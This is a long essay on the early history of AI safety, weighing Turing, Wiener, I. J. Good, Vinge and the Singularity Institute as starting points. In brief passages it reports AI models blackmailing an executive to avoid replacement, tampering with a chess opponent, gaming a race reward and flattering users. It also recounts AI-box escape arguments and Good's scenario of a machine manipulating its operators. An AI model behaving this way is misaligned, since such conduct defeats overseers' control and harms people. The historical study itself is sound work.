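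A critic could accept everything Turing wrote in 1951 and still object to starting the history with him, because it led to no further work on the problem. He proposed no research on keeping machines under control and founded no group to work on it. He had also become absorbed in a mathematical theory of how living things acquire their shape. His last broadcast on thinking machines was in January 1952. The police arrested him the following month for a relationship with another man, which was then a crime, and he died in 1954. His 1950 paper became a classic, and philosophers and computer scientists argued for decades about whether a machine could think, but his predictions about control attracted no comparable following. Wikipedia's editors gave him a prominent place in their history of existential risk only after the subject was well established.

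The usual reply is that Turing's influence did not depend on print. I. J. Good, his colleague at Bletchley Park, told the magazine *Omni* in 1979 that in the early 1940s he used to have long conversations with colleagues about machine intelligence "and its ramifications". The remark makes it quite likely that Turing contributed to Good's interest in the subject, but Good did not name the colleagues in it, and it does not show that he and Turing talked about machines taking control.

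The reply also weakens the case for starting with the 1951 lecture. If Turing influenced Good at Bletchley, he did so years before he wrote the sentence that Wikipedia quotes, and Good may also have influenced him. A history that traced influence would have to begin with their wartime conversations, and much of the evidence for those comes from what the participants remembered decades later.

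## Beginning with Norbert Wiener

Norbert Wiener's warning reached a much larger audience than Turing's prediction that machines would take control, which stayed obscure for decades. Wiener gave it as a lecture on 27 December 1959, at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the association's journal, *Science*, printed a version the following May. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces press coverage of Wiener's warnings, including the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil".

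### The argument of 1960

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". The paper opens with the popular belief he was rejecting, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. People who believed this assumed that they could always interfere with a machine, so they dismissed Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would take over.

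His main evidence was a checkers program that IBM already had running. The simplest game-playing program gives each possible move a score, based on factors such as the pieces it would gain or lose. Each factor has a fixed weight, so an opponent can learn the program's habits and exploit them. A learning program also goes back over earlier games, works out which weights would have fitted the wins best, and plays on with those. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener wrote, the checkers program could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had chosen the factors but not the final weights, and might not foresee the tactics that followed. Chess programs were weaker, at the level of a fair amateur. (Some of Wiener's friends expected one to play like a master within 10 to 25 years. A chess computer called Belle managed it in 1983.)

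Wiener then considered speed. He accepted that people could probably understand any machine eventually, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. A machine can pose this problem by being faster than people, even if it isn't cleverer. By the time a driver sees a wall and reacts, the car may have hit it. Control also depends on feedback, meaning information about what the machine is doing. Without it, an operator doesn't know when to press an off switch. Wiener compared such an operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because the body sends no signals about its position.

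A mistake in a machine's original instructions becomes much more serious if people cannot correct the machine in time. Wiener imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear missiles. Its makers would have to train it on war games because they could not train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country to win on points. On a smaller scale, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody would buy.

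Wiener thought that old stories about magic had already described this kind of failure, because their magic is "literal-minded". The sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then comes to tell him that the machinery has killed his son, and gives him £200 in consolation. The father wishes his son back, hears a ghost knock at the door, and uses his last wish to send it away. Wiener's third story, about a fisherman in the *Arabian Nights* who frees a genie, fits less well because the genie has sworn to kill the fisherman and so is hostile rather than literal-minded.

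Wiener also drew a comparison with slavery. Slave owners wanted slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought complete intelligence and complete obedience were incompatible. He thought a clever Greek slave must often have controlled a less intelligent Roman master. The danger here is that the slave may not obey at all, whereas the apprentice's broom is dangerous because it obeys too well. Wiener treated both dangers as parts of one problem, which makes it easy for later readers to find their own version of that problem in the article.

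### What the ellipsis removes

The sentence that Wikipedia's editors quote comes straight after the wish stories. The table compares their version with the original.

| Part of the sentence | Wiener in *Science* | Wikipedia's version |
|---|---|---|
| What people cannot do | "efficiently interfere" | "interfere effectively" |
| At what point | "once we have started it" | Omitted |
| Why they cannot | The action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the data to intervene in time | Omitted |
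| What they must be sure of | That the machine's purpose is the one they "really desire" | The same |
| Closing contrast | "not merely a colorful imitation of it" | Omitted, with no ellipsis |

The change from "efficiently" to "effectively" barely changes the meaning. The editors may have taken it from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, their other source for the quotation. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a paper on AI in education, drops the adverb. That makes the claim stronger than Wiener's, because the sentence is now about machines that people cannot interfere with at all.

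The missing reason matters more. Wiener's machine is hard to stop because it acts too fast for anyone to see what is going wrong. Without that clause, many readers will probably imagine a machine that resists being stopped, since Wikipedia's article later discusses systems that might evade shutdown. Slower operation or better monitoring could solve Wiener's problem but might do little about a machine that hides what it is doing.

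Wiener gave the same reason in the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), in reply to people who said they could turn off a learning machine whenever they liked. According to an extract in Goodreads' *Cybernetics Quotes*, they would need to know "whether the danger point has come" to turn it off effectively.

Wiener's first readers, in 1960, would probably have associated "irrevocable" with missiles, because he had discussed "push-button war" earlier in the article. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) explains that a president who sent bombers to attack had two or three hours before they passed the point of no return. Missiles left only a few minutes for the decision, and nobody could recall them.

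The shortened quotation still represents Wiener's conclusion fairly, which is about purposes in both versions. But it makes his warning sound more general and more modern than it was.

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960, in an article subtitled "A Refutation". According to extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer has specified. Samuel wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or regard the human will as an illusion.

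Samuel knew the program far better than Wiener did, but much of his reply does not address Wiener's argument, which does not require a machine with a will. The bottle factory has no will, and it ruins its owner by carrying out the purpose that somebody gave it. Samuel's remark about subsidiary intentions even supports Wiener's argument. In Russell's coffee example, staying switched on is a subsidiary intention that follows from the order, although nobody asked for it.

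Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that nobody put in has not held up well. Turing replied to Hartree that people need not know what their orders will lead to, and this was true of Samuel's own checkers program, which learned to beat him. The developers of a modern neural network choose the data and the training method, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and nobody can fully interpret those numbers.

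Some results look much like Wiener's victory on points. In 2016 OpenAI described a program trained on a boat-racing game that scored highly by circling and hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. In 2025 Palisade Research told language models to beat a stronger chess program, and some tried to modify or delete their opponent.

Samuel didn't change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In March 1981 he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani comments on one of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s. In his drafts, Samuel (1981) praised that paper as level-headed but wrote that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and that the fears had turned out to be "largely unjustified". This was a reasonable verdict on the computers of 1981, though few of them could do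 much without a person to act on their output.

Samuel and Wiener agreed on more than the word "refutation" suggests, since both blamed people for the danger. Samuel quoted with approval Wiener's earlier remark that it lay in human "stupidities and shortcomings", not in any independent will of the machine. In the *U.S. News & World Report* interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener likewise called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". They disagreed about whether a competent programmer could foresee what a learning machine would do, and Wiener was right about that.

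### A problem for engineers

A history of AI safety that starts with Wiener starts with a technical problem, which he stated in a leading journal and illustrated with working software. An expert replied within months. Wiener's argument doesn't depend on conscious machines or an intelligence explosion, and he expected the brain to remain better than any machine at some level of reasoning "for a long time at least". The argument therefore also applies to systems that nobody would call superintelligent, such as a recommendation program that maximises clicks at its users' expense.

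Beginning with Wiener also connects the field to control engineering. During the Second World War, he worked on predicting the paths of aircraft so that anti-aircraft guns could hit them, and cybernetics grew partly out of that work. An automatic control system measures the gap between a result and a target, and acts to close it. The engineer has to supply the target, and if it is wrong, a better controller only reaches the wrong result more reliably. On this account, AI alignment is an old engineering problem applied to more powerful systems. Engineers who would ignore a history that begins with a futurist mailing list may take this one more seriously.

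Oren Etzioni had argued that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They argued that the risk came from deploying an optimising system "more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", whose effects might be unpredictable and irreversible. In their view, this risk did not depend on machines becoming conscious or malevolent. They wrote that Wiener had clearly stated the problem in 1960 and that nobody had solved it since.

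They also named Turing, Good and Marvin Minsky among those who had pointed to the risks. Russell's centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, posted the article on its website, and Bostrom's Oxford institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, also publicised it. Etzioni's response apologised for quoting a personal insult to Bostrom and did not dispute the claim about Wiener.

The claim needs qualifying because Dafoe and Russell described a machine more intelligent than the people who gave it its objectives, while Wiener had written that a machine could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people. His comparison with the clever slave is closer to their problem than his sentence about purposes.

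### Rediscovery or descent

In 2013 Jonah Sinick posted extracts from the 1960 article on LessWrong, after noticing how strongly they overlapped with ideas discussed there. Sinick compared passages with two works by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the post "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" and *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). Sinick also drew a comparison with a debate about whether people would build AI that only gives advice or AI that acts on its own.

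The post is some evidence against tracing the singularitarians' ideas back to Wiener. By 2013 the Singularity Institute was thirteen years old, and LessWrong's readers had been discussing badly specified wishes for years. If Wiener had been a familiar source, the overlap would hardly have been worth a post. This suggests that people in the community rediscovered the problem and later found that Wiener had already described it. Some of the founders may still have read him, since people often forget or don't mention where they met an idea.

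Another, simpler explanation for the likeness is that Wiener and Yudkowsky both started from stories about wishes that go wrong. In Yudkowsky's post, someone asks a wish-granting device to get their mother out of a burning building, which it does by blowing the building up. Two people who know such stories and think about computers could easily reach the same conclusion independently.

Freethink says Wiener's concerns have "no doubt influenced" those of his successors, but cites no letter, citation or recollection as evidence. Sinick claimed only an overlap, and Dafoe and Russell claimed only that Wiener had stated the problem early. Wiener could have influenced the founders of the 2000s indirectly, since Hong says his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), was widely read and reviewed. But the connection Wiener himself documented was to an earlier writer, Butler, whom he named several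 times. Until someone finds that the founders acknowledged Wiener in a similar way, it is safer to call him a precursor than a source.

Historians of other subjects have also claimed Wiener as a forerunner. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes another of his 1960 texts, from the proceedings of a philosophy conference in New York. There he wrote that increasingly complex programming raised questions "of a quasi-moral and a quasi-human nature", and again observed that people expect a slave to be both intelligent and subservient. The history connects this observation to the question of what people might owe to machines. In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, the philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum says Wiener foresaw the social and ethical effects of information technology as a whole. For Hong, the *Science* article symbolises a new way of thinking about people and machines in the 1960s, a time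 of anxiety over automation and nuclear war. Wiener wrote about all of these subjects, and later readers chose to make him the first alignment researcher.

### Labour, war and the people in charge

Wiener had publicly voiced worries about machines for more than a decade before 1960, and much of his concern was about people with power over other people. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he predicted an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. He had already tried to warn trade unions, and in a passage from *Cybernetics* (1948) quoted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he complained that union officials were unprepared for questions about "the very existence of labor".

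Wikipedia's AI safety article quotes a passage about learning machines from Wiener's 1949 essay but leaves out the essay's warning, reported by VICE, of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty".

Wiener's timing was poor. Samuel pointed out in 1981 that Wiener and most of his contemporaries had underestimated how hard it would be to connect computers to the physical world, where even menial factory jobs depend on vision. Growing demand for data processing had also protected many office jobs. Samuel still thought Wiener's assessment of the automatic factory's effect on society was valid.

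The war changed Wiener's conduct. In 1947 he publicly refused to send a copy of a wartime paper to a researcher working on guided missiles. His 1956 autobiography, in a passage quoted by IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), describes a move from the "greatest secrecy" to the "greatest publicity" about the dangers of the new technology. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he worried more that a small group of people would use machines to control everyone else than that machines would seize power by themselves. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he returned to the people in command and criticised "gadget worshipers", who like to hand decisions to a machine partly to avoid responsibility for the results.

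In the examples that lead up to Wiener's famous sentence, a machine's purpose is set by a government at war or the owner of a bottle factory. Readers who see the sentence without these examples can easily misread its "we" as humanity. If the factory owner wants to run the factory without workers and buys machines that do so, the machines are aligned by the usual definition, because they pursue the goal their user intended, but the workers still lose their jobs. A weapon that carries out a reckless commander's orders as intended raises the same problem.

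Leaving out unemployment is reasonable in an article on AI alignment but harder to defend in a history of AI safety, which covers misuse as well as accidents. The omission makes Wiener look like a forerunner only of researchers who study machines' goals, when he was just as much a forerunner of people who criticise the owners of AI companies.

Wiener's 1960 article goes on to discuss science itself a few paragraphs after the sentence about purposes that Wikipedia quotes. Wiener wrote that science develops so slowly that "50 years are as a day" in a person's life, so individual scientists see very little of what their work leads to. He rejected the "naive assumption" that the faster people rushed to use their new powers, the better the result would be. Anyone arguing today for slower AI development could quote that passage.

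## Beginning with I. J. Good

I. J. Good, the main statistician in Turing's wartime codebreaking team, was in more of a hurry than Wiener. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine."

Most of the 58 pages of "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" are about how brains store and recall meaning, and how a machine might do the same. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, to learn from reward and punishment as a child does, and to be very good at ordinary language. This fairly describes a modern language model, although modern models don't link artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters, as he suggested. Later writers quote a single paragraph on the third page.

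### What Good argued and what he assumed

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

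| Step | Support in Good's paper |
|---|---|
| People can build a machine with ordinary human intelligence | Mostly a theory of how the brain works, which Good called speculative |
| For about twice the cost, they could make it ultraintelligent | "Fairly probable", with no calculation |
| It could design better machines than people can | Follows from the definition |
| Its successors would go on improving until they left people far behind | "Unquestionably", with no argument |
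| It would be docile | A condition, with no argument that it would hold |

The explosion itself has the least support. A machine that is better at design than its makers can probably improve on their work at least once, but an explosion needs the improvements to continue. If each new machine is 10% better than the last, the machines will double in ability every seven or eight generations. But if the first improvement is 10% and each later one is half the size of the one before, they will never be more than about 21% better than the first machine. Good gave no reason to expect one pattern over the other. He also didn't show that each redesign would be quick, and improvements that took decades each would hardly be an explosion.

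In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) considered it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. If it did have one, he hoped that specially bred human geniuses would produce the explosion in science instead. An editor of the book added in brackets that some problems, such as psychical research, might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time.

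Good's condition that the machine be docile is also harder to meet than it sounds. People would depend on the machine to tell them how to control it, so they would already need enough control to get honest instructions. In 1965, Good offered no way to gain that initial control.

### A case for building

Good then estimated the machine's value. Another writer had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million or more. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a "keynes" to build it, but he thought the machine would be so valuable that even a tiny chance of success would justify the expense.

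Good admitted that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might instead make the human race redundant. This weakens his calculation more than he acknowledged, because a tiny chance of an enormous loss counts against building the machine as much as an equal chance of an equally large benefit counts for it. Good mentioned the possibility in one sentence, then went on to discuss costs and design.

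A history that quotes only the paragraph about the explosion can therefore make a funding proposal look like a warning. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, complained that writers almost always leave out both the opening sentence and the condition about docility. He was right about the opening sentence, which neither *Timeline of AI safety* nor the history by Burden et al. quotes, but both include the condition.

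Julius Lukasiewicz repeated Good's opening almost word for word in 1974, in a passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. He changed "depends" to "may depend" and added that the machine might take over and make people redundant. Lukasiewicz has his own row in *Timeline of AI safety*, but his wording makes it very likely that he had read Good, so he should not count as having reached the idea independently.

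### Before and after the famous paper

*Timeline of AI safety* gives 1965 as the year Good wrote the paper and 1966 as the year of publication. By Good's account, he finished the first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. Virginia Tech's 2005 reprint gives the copyright date as 1965.

The idea is older than any of these dates. In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), Good described an "explosion" that would begin once people put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. He thought the result could be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". This passage is much closer to the alignment problem than the 1965 paragraph, which has nothing about the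 machine's aims.

Good also expected a very short transition from having no very good machines to having a great many. He favoured research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

In both 1962 and 1965, Good cited his own 1951 review of a book by the physicist Douglas Hartree. John von Neumann had said in 1949 that machines' production of ever more complex machines could become "explosive". The year 1965 is therefore a better date for the phrase "intelligence explosion" than for the idea.

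Good's later work makes him look more like a founder of AI safety than his famous paper does. In a 1970 article, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes at length, he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, and called for "an association for considering it". This contradicts the claim in Wikipedia's article on existential risk that Good made no call to action.

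Good also explained in 1970 why an off switch might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. People would therefore have to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. In 1951, Turing had mentioned turning off the power but had not considered that a machine might make this difficult.

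### How far Good changed his mind

After Good died in 2009, Barrat visited his friends in Virginia. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend of about thirty years, remembered that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and later gave Barrat a copy of a biographical note. Good had written it, playfully and in the third person, when he received the IEEE Computer Society's 1998 Computer Pioneer Award. In the note, he said he had written the opening sentence of his 1965 paper during the Cold War, and now suspected that the word "survival" in it should be replaced by "extinction". He wrote that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings.

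The evidence is good but thin. Barrat quoted the note directly, and Pendleton remembered the change before she found the document. But nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thought probably only Pendleton had known it existed. Barrat was also pleased to find an ally, since his book argues that an intelligence explosion would end badly. He was careless with some of the background. He gave Good's year of birth as 1915, but *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996) gives 9 December 1916. He also wrote that Turing was working at the National Physical Laboratory when he was arrested, but Turing had moved to Manchester years earlier. These mistakes do not affect the quotation, but they are a reason to want a second person to publish the note.

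"Change of mind" may also be too strong. Barrat had thought of Good as an optimist like Ray Kurzweil, but Good had already written about extermination in 1959 and, in 1970, about machines imprisoning their opponents. By 1998 he seems to have changed his estimate of which outcome was more likely and stopped believing that building the machine quickly would save anyone.

### From Good to the Singularity Institute

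Good's connection to the organisations of the 2000s is better documented than Turing's or Wiener's. Successive texts repeated his argument and credited him by name. Turing's prediction, by contrast, was hard to find for decades, and a LessWrong user was still pointing out Wiener's relevance in 2013.

The most important of these texts is Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge quoted Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and his prediction of an intelligence explosion, including the condition that the machine be docile. He then objected that Good had not pursued the "most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

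Vinge had two arguments against relying on control. The first was that physical confinement would fail. He compared the machine to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, and who, given several years of their own time, could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. The second was that rules built into the machine's mind, as in Asimov's stories, would make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals if they were strict enough to be safe, so competition would favour the dangerous machines. Vinge thought competition would also defeat laws against the technology, since a ban would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He named physical extinction as one possible result.

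Much of what later readers find alarming in Good's argument comes from Vinge, who kept Good's idea that machines would design ever better machines but rejected his hope that they would be docile enough to tell people how to control them.

The connection between Vinge and the singularitarians is also documented. In September 1998, Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky both took part in a discussion of Vinge's singularity on the Extropians list, a mailing list for enthusiasts about future technology (selected posts in Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Less than two years later, Yudkowsky and his co-founders put Vinge's word in the name of the Singularity Institute. In a paper from the institute, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) opened with a quotation from Vinge, used Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" for the central event, and recommended ways to make a controlled explosion more likely than an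 uncontrolled one.

These documents show that people cited Good, but they don't show that people learned the idea from him. Vinge's own list of his non-fiction, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, describes a January 1983 piece in *Omni* as his first in print on the Singularity, ten years before the essay that quotes Good. Vinge had certainly come across Good's thinking by then, because he clearly remembered hearing in the 1960s about Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which is to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. But he also gave science fiction writers much of the credit for noticing the singularity. Yudkowsky could have taken all he needed from Vinge without reading Good's paper, and the 2012 paper shows what the institute's researchers were citing twelve years after the institute began, not what its founders had read. Even so, nobody has produced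 a comparable set of documents for Turing or Wiener.

Good's argument also reached academic philosophy. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), credited Good with the basic argument and restated it as premises. In those premises, "AI" means a machine with human-level intelligence, "AI+" one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" one far more intelligent still.

1. There will be AI before long.
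2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each claim has the qualification "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines gets in the way. Vinge had thought competition would prevent such a decision. Chalmers also allowed more time than Good, since "before long" could mean within centuries. To support the third premise, which contains the step Good had called unquestionable, Chalmers argued that a more intelligent system would be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Readers who doubt the explosion can now say which premise they reject.

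### A subject about superintelligence

A history that starts with Good presents AI safety as a subject about superintelligence. The main questions become when the first ultraintelligent machine will arrive, how quickly it will improve, and whether anyone can control it. If one machine will determine the future, a biased hiring program or a badly run company looks like a distraction, and misuse matters mainly before the intelligence explosion. Researchers who think such a machine is near have good reason to focus on it. But starting the history here makes their priorities look like the definition of the field.

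Much safety work on language models does not depend on the idea of an intelligence explosion. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. That June, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies worked as email assistants at a fictional firm. Some of them blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. Good's 1970 passage on machines that outmanoeuvre their operators is relevant to that result, but the models were far from ultraintelligent by his definition. Researchers can study such behaviour by experiment. Burden et al. connect the growth of this kind of work after 2014 to the success of neural networks, which gave people a better idea of what advanced AI might look like.

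Other recent work has revived Good's question. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses the company's Gemini models to write and improve programs. It had sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the total training time by 1%. By 2026 the leading companies were using their models for much of the programming, and some of the research, that went into later models. Good's definition was therefore stricter than his argument requires, because a machine that is good at AI research can start improving machines without surpassing people at everything.

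Researchers now try to measure the step that Good did not argue for. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought asked how much more efficient AI software becomes each time the total research effort behind it doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, automated research could keep speeding up without more computer chips. If it less than doubles, progress would slow unless something else increased, as in the example where each improvement is half the size of the last.

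Institutions still matter even if an intelligence explosion is possible. Companies decide how much of their research to hand over to machines, and governments can influence how many chips those companies have. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lists AI self-improvement alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, so its staff have to watch for both an explosion and misuse. Good also considered institutions. In 1962 he wrote about the unemployment that intelligent machines would cause, and he wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he expected the two machines to meet at a summit conference and decide to merge.

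## Beginning with the singularitarians of 2000

The founders of the Singularity Institute mainly wanted to build an intelligent machine soon, and became worried about the dangers later. A history that starts with them therefore begins with enthusiasts, even though the institute looks like a late answer to I. J. Good's call in 1970 for an association to consider the dangers of such machines.

### "As fast as possible"

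Yudkowsky took the idea of the singularity from Vernor Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 post, he recalled borrowing Vinge's book *True Names* from a library and cited the page and paragraph where he read that the world would one day pass "beyond our understanding". He first thought that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

On 18 November 1996, a few months after reading Vinge, Yudkowsky, then seventeen, announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity". In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) recommended the essay to "all humans on the planet Earth" and mentioned its "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. The message also advertised a practical guide to raising human intelligence. Nothing in it suggests that minds smarter than people might be dangerous.

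By 1 January 2000 he had a plan. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, gave a target date of 2010, provided that work started soon. The plan did begin with a danger, but the danger was not AI. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, feared that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter molecule by molecule, would produce weapons able to destroy all life on Earth. He thought a mind smarter than any human could prevent this, so people had to create one before the weapons arrived. The plan had roughly five steps:

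1. Volunteers would write an open-source framework for AI, with help from a new programming language called Flare.
2. Businesses would adopt the framework because it made software cheaper to write, and an AI industry would grow up around it.
3. Researchers would build a "seed AI", less intelligent than a person at first but able to redesign itself, and to do so better each time.
4. When the seed AI showed enough promise, the institute would quietly rent a supercomputer and run it.
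5. The resulting superintelligence would develop nanotechnology and spread tiny machines around the world in secret, until they could disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

At that point, he wrote, the death of 150,000 people a day would come to "a screeching halt".

Yudkowsky expected opposition. He wrote that supporters should resist any regulation of AI and evade it if they lost. They should keep copies of their work in several countries, be prepared to move the project to Australia or China, and remember that they might have to go underground. The easiest path required rich supporters in Silicon Valley, no interference from politicians and "no fad television programs about the Singularity". *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), a companion document from the same day, predicted a madhouse if the Singularity happened in public. By 2023 Yudkowsky was campaigning for a halt to advanced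 AI development.

### How safety came in

Five weeks after the institute's founding on 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan obsolete. The newer version of *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes a shift from general talk about the singularity to a more precise approach to safe, self-improving AI. In his own note on the plan, Yudkowsky gives a different reason and does not mention safety. He had come to think that a private team could build a seed AI with fewer resources than he had supposed, and so might not need an AI industry or open-source volunteers.

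His earlier beliefs help to explain this. *That Tiny Note of Discord*, an essay republished on Read the Sequences, describes his 1997 view that any superintelligence would understand what was right better than people could, and would automatically do it. On that view, nobody needed to give the machine good values, and every year of delay meant more deaths.

He gave up this belief slowly. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (Read the Sequences), he recalled that by 2000 he was thinking full-time about how to put morality into an AI. By 2001 he had dropped the assumption that AI could not be dangerous, but he still wanted the institute to start programming as soon as it had the money. *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes him as giving increasing weight to the possibility that he was wrong, without ever admitting that he had been.

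These accounts are the main evidence for what he believed and when. He wrote them in 2008, after he had become much more cautious, and warned in the last of them that "memory fades", but they are unflattering enough to be credible.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the institute's first long text about making AI safe, came out on 15 June 2001. It described the mental design that a benevolent AI would need. It also examined how an AI's psychology might differ from a person's, and argued that designers could decide some of the differences. This was a change from trusting any superintelligence to be good. Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier obsolete, including this document.

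In March and July 2002, Yudkowsky tested Vinge's argument that nobody could keep a superhuman mind locked up. He played the AI in a typed conversation, and another person played a gatekeeper who had to decide whether to release it. Both gatekeepers let it out. Neither conversation became public, so it's hard to know whether the experiments showed anything beyond his persuasiveness.

The institute still meant to build the machine itself. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told readers of the SL4 mailing list that it needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. (SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale of how startling a future people could calmly discuss.) The older version of *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* has the purposes that the institute gave on its tax returns:

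| Years | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" artificial general intelligence, and foster a community of researchers |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and otherwise improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", and build it "as necessary" |

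The word "safe" first appeared in 2007, but Ben Goertzel also became the institute's director of research that year. In 2008 the institute gave a grant that helped to found OpenCog, his open-source project to build artificial general intelligence. The timeline dates Yudkowsky's change of mind to 2000–2003, so at least five years later his institute was funding work towards the kind of machine he had come to fear. Goertzel left the post in 2010, after the institute lost interest in OpenCog.

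By 2010 the emphasis had clearly changed. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues wrote that the Singularity Institute did not know when an intelligence explosion would happen but wanted to work out how to make its consequences good. It is easier to defend 2001, 2003, 2007 or 2010 than 2000 as the year the institute became a safety organisation.

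### Ten rows before the founding

*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* begins with Yudkowsky's birth in 1979 and has ten rows before the institute's founding. Nine are about his birth, writings, mailing list or change of mind, and the other is about the first email on SL4. The first period in the summary table, 1998 to 2002, starts two years before the founding and covers only his documents and the programming language he proposed.

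The row for 2000–2003 is close to Yudkowsky's own account of himself. It describes his "coming of age", a phrase that LessWrong also uses as the title of a collection of his posts, including *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). The compilers adopted his view as well as the phrase, writing that he "realizes" a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He was probably right, but "realizes" presents his later opinion as a discovery and turns the institute's early years into a conversion story.

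Yudkowsky put his work online and dated it carefully, down to version 2.2.0 of one document, so a compiler working from web archives will naturally find him first. An institutional history would need different rows. The first row of type "Financial" is for Peter Thiel's donations of 2005–06, so a reader cannot learn who paid for the first five years. The rows also don't show what Brian and Sabine Atkins did after the founding, or how three people with a plan for 2010 decided what to do when the plan fell behind schedule.

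### Who made it their work

Supporters of a start in 2000 can concede that Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good wrote about the problem first. They claim that these earlier authors remarked on it and went back to other things, while the founders of the Singularity Institute made it their work. The founders set up a charity, published guidelines for AI developers in June 2001, moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and held their first large conference, at Stanford, in 2006.

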